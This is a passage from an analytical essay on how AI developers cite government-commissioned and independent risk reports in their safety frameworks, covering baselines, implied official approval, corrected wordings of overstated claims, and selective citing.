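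A developer that measures its model's risk against a moving baseline of existing AI tools can cite an alarming report as reassurance. Bengio and colleagues write that there is more evidence of attackers using AI in real cyber-attacks. Most readers would take this as a reason for caution, but a developer could cite the same passage to argue that attackers already have AI tools, so one more model makes little difference. That may be right, but the passage doesn't include how useful those tools are, so the developer would need to test its model against them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a similar process, in which the company picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and others', and runs evaluations on them.

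Official test results can add to a developer's authority, especially when they name the models tested, as CAISI's do, but their age matters a great deal. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Newer models have gone well beyond that, so a developer that used that figure as a current baseline in December would make its model's advance look larger than it was.

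An old report suits a developer that needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The baseline is a world that has "only" the best AI models of 2023, and the footnote that sets it cites no report. Citing the British papers from that year would give outsiders something to check the comparison against, although those papers contain more judgement than measurement.

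A government document's official standing is also useful when a developer has to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic. The forum's 2025 report cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The report also quotes the definition used by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, which mentions "extraordinary levels of mass casualties" but gives no number. The forum attributes both definitions correctly and uses them only to show how governments define severe events.

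Where to draw such a line is partly a question of values, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to answer it for the public. But the register applies the same definition to other events, such as floods, so the definition isn't evidence that AI could cause an event that severe. The developers' industry body cites the register's threshold, but that doesn't mean developers have adopted it. The forum's description of the harms that frameworks cover uses a similar sum of money, in dollars, but replaces the 1,000 deaths with "severe harm to many people". The forum acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition.

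### Suggesting official approval

No risk report can show that a government approves of a developer's framework, because none of them examines the framework and reaches a decision on it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, states that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". Quoting the Indian minister's foreword would not show approval either. It says the report highlights "practical approaches" such as "'if-then' safety commitments", and most frameworks do use this method, in which the company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. But the foreword describes only the general method as practical and does not approve any company's version of it.

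Companies more often suggest official support by describing how their frameworks came about. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) begins by tracing its origins to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024 "with the support of governments from around the world". Microsoft does not claim that these governments approved the framework it wrote afterwards, but readers could easily take the phrase as praise for the framework itself because it appears in the opening paragraph.

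The forum's 2026 report similarly describes framework components as "in line with" the commitments. This is the industry's own judgement. It may be correct, but mentioning commitments made at a government summit does not make it more official.

Microsoft also says that it follows "existing best practice defined in leading standards and frameworks" on security. Its examples include two NIST publications, a report from the think tank RAND on protecting model weights, and *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which is guidance from American and allied security agencies. These are sensible references for an engineer. RAND's report does set out a framework of security levels, so the description isn't false, but its listing alongside NIST's work doesn't show that a government has adopted those levels.

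The most official-looking example is a GOV.UK page from October 2023, labelled "policy paper", that links to the safety policies of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The UK government says there that it asked the companies to outline their policies and that publishing them would help transparency, but it does not say that any of the policies is good enough. The label applies to the government's page, so a listed company can say that the government requested its policy, but not that the government approved it.

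The UK government meant its companion guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, as a "point of reference" for such policies, and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". A company that followed its every suggestion could therefore say that it had used official guidance, but it would have no official finding that it had done so properly.

Approval requires a decision about the specific document, such as the EU's judgement that its Code of Practice is adequate. Even that judgement covers only the code, not what each signatory does. Anthropic's policy accepts that a company shouldn't be the final judge of its own safety case. It says third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports. A critical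 review by a named outsider would tell readers more about a framework than a long list of government reports that never mention it.

### Two claims rewritten

Consider the sentence "The US government has found that AI poses an extinction-level threat." It refers to the Gladstone action plan and gets almost everything wrong. The authors worked for a contractor. "Found" suggests that the government investigated the question and accepted an answer. "Poses" turns a worst case into a present fact, and there is no date. An accurate version is longer:

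In March 2024 the private company Gladstone AI published a report by Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall, which warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The US State Department commissioned the report, but a notice in it says the authors' views do not reflect those of the department or the US government.

A one-line citation can leave out the authors' names to make room for the qualifications: "A 2024 report that the State Department commissioned but did not endorse warned that AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction."

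The International AI Safety Report needs a similar correction in a sentence such as "Thirty governments have found that AI can help novices make biological weapons." The finding behind it is narrower:

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published on 3 February 2026, states that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio wrote the report. The UK commissioned it and other governments supported it, but it does not necessarily represent those governments' views.

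A test that can't rule out a novice succeeding doesn't show that a novice would succeed, and neither do the safeguards the companies added. Adding them may still have been wise, since being wrong could do enormous harm.

The longer sentence also shows that the companies made the decisions it describes. A developer that cites this passage as outside support for its worries about biological weapons may partly be citing its own decision, as described in Bengio's report. The passage better supports the claim that several companies faced the same uncertainty.

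### Does a missing endorsement matter?

One view is that a government's endorsement adds nothing to a report's value as evidence. If a bridge inspector finds cracks, the cracks are there whether or not the council accepts the report. On this view, independence from governments makes the evidence better, because scientists who don't need a minister's consent can publish awkward findings, and can publish them before they are out of date. It also implies that a developer shouldn't wait for governments to endorse a warning before acting on it.

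The opposing view is that governments, unlike scientists, can act on a finding, and that endorsement shows which governments will act and answer for the result. Readers want to know who will deal with a danger as well as what it is, and a developer that cites an unendorsed warning can't tell them whether any public body is preparing for it. If the warning proves wrong, or everyone ignores it, no minister has to explain why.

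A government's endorsement usually adds little evidence for a report's claims, but it can add some, because the government may have relevant information that the independent experts lack. For instance, an intelligence agency that has watched a group try to buy dangerous materials may have good private reasons to agree with a public report on biological weapons. Its agreement would then be some evidence for the report, though outsiders could not easily tell how much.

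A report that no official could edit may still depend on test results that developers chose to share, so readers have reason to check its independence from both governments and companies.

The second view is right that somebody has to act, but it overstates what endorsement shows. The British government endorsed Clifford's plan and then responded to several of his recommendations by promising to explore them. Endorsement shows who can fairly be asked about a finding later. Evidence that anyone will act has to come from something like a budget, a deadline or a law.

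The kind of report a developer should cite depends on the claim in its framework. A developer needs good evidence to claim that its model could help an attacker, and an independent report may be the best available. If it claims that governments are preparing for this danger, it needs a government's own statement, which independent science cannot replace.

### Selective citing

Because these reports have mixed standing, a developer can plausibly claim a report's authority when a finding suits it and deny that authority when a finding doesn't. Suppose a company states in its framework that its list of risks "reflects the findings of a report backed by 30 governments". A year later, a regulator points to a passage in the same report which suggests that the company's safeguards are too weak. The company quotes the report's disclaimer and replies that the report is only the opinion of some academics.

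Nothing in the sample shows a developer doing this. NVIDIA's document comes closest to a related problem, citing a report to support the risks a company lists while leaving out another risk the report covers. In it, Simkin and colleagues name four hazards that frontier models may present: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They leave out loss of control, although it is one of the main subjects of the British discussion paper they cite.

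The omission could be innocent. The list begins with "in particular", so it may not be complete, and NVIDIA's scoring system treats a model's autonomy as a source of risk in its own right. The company also had no frontier models in development that it could lose control of. Still, a reader told that existing literature "confirmed" the list would not guess that the same literature contained another serious candidate.

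A company can treat a report differently for different purposes without being selective. For example, it can accept the report's evidence while correctly pointing out that no government has endorsed it. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and says that the company deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. Anthropic states this difference in standards openly, and the difference doesn't depend on which definition is more flattering.

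The fairest test of a company's citations is whether it describes a report the same way when it dislikes the finding. The company could make this easy to check by writing one description of each report, covering its author, commissioner and disclaimer, and using it in everything it publishes. It could also say which of a report's main risks it left out of its framework, and why. The same test should apply to campaigners who call alarming reports official and reassuring ones compromised.

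Selective citing also carries a legal risk, because a framework that cites a report can help show that the company knew of the report's warnings.
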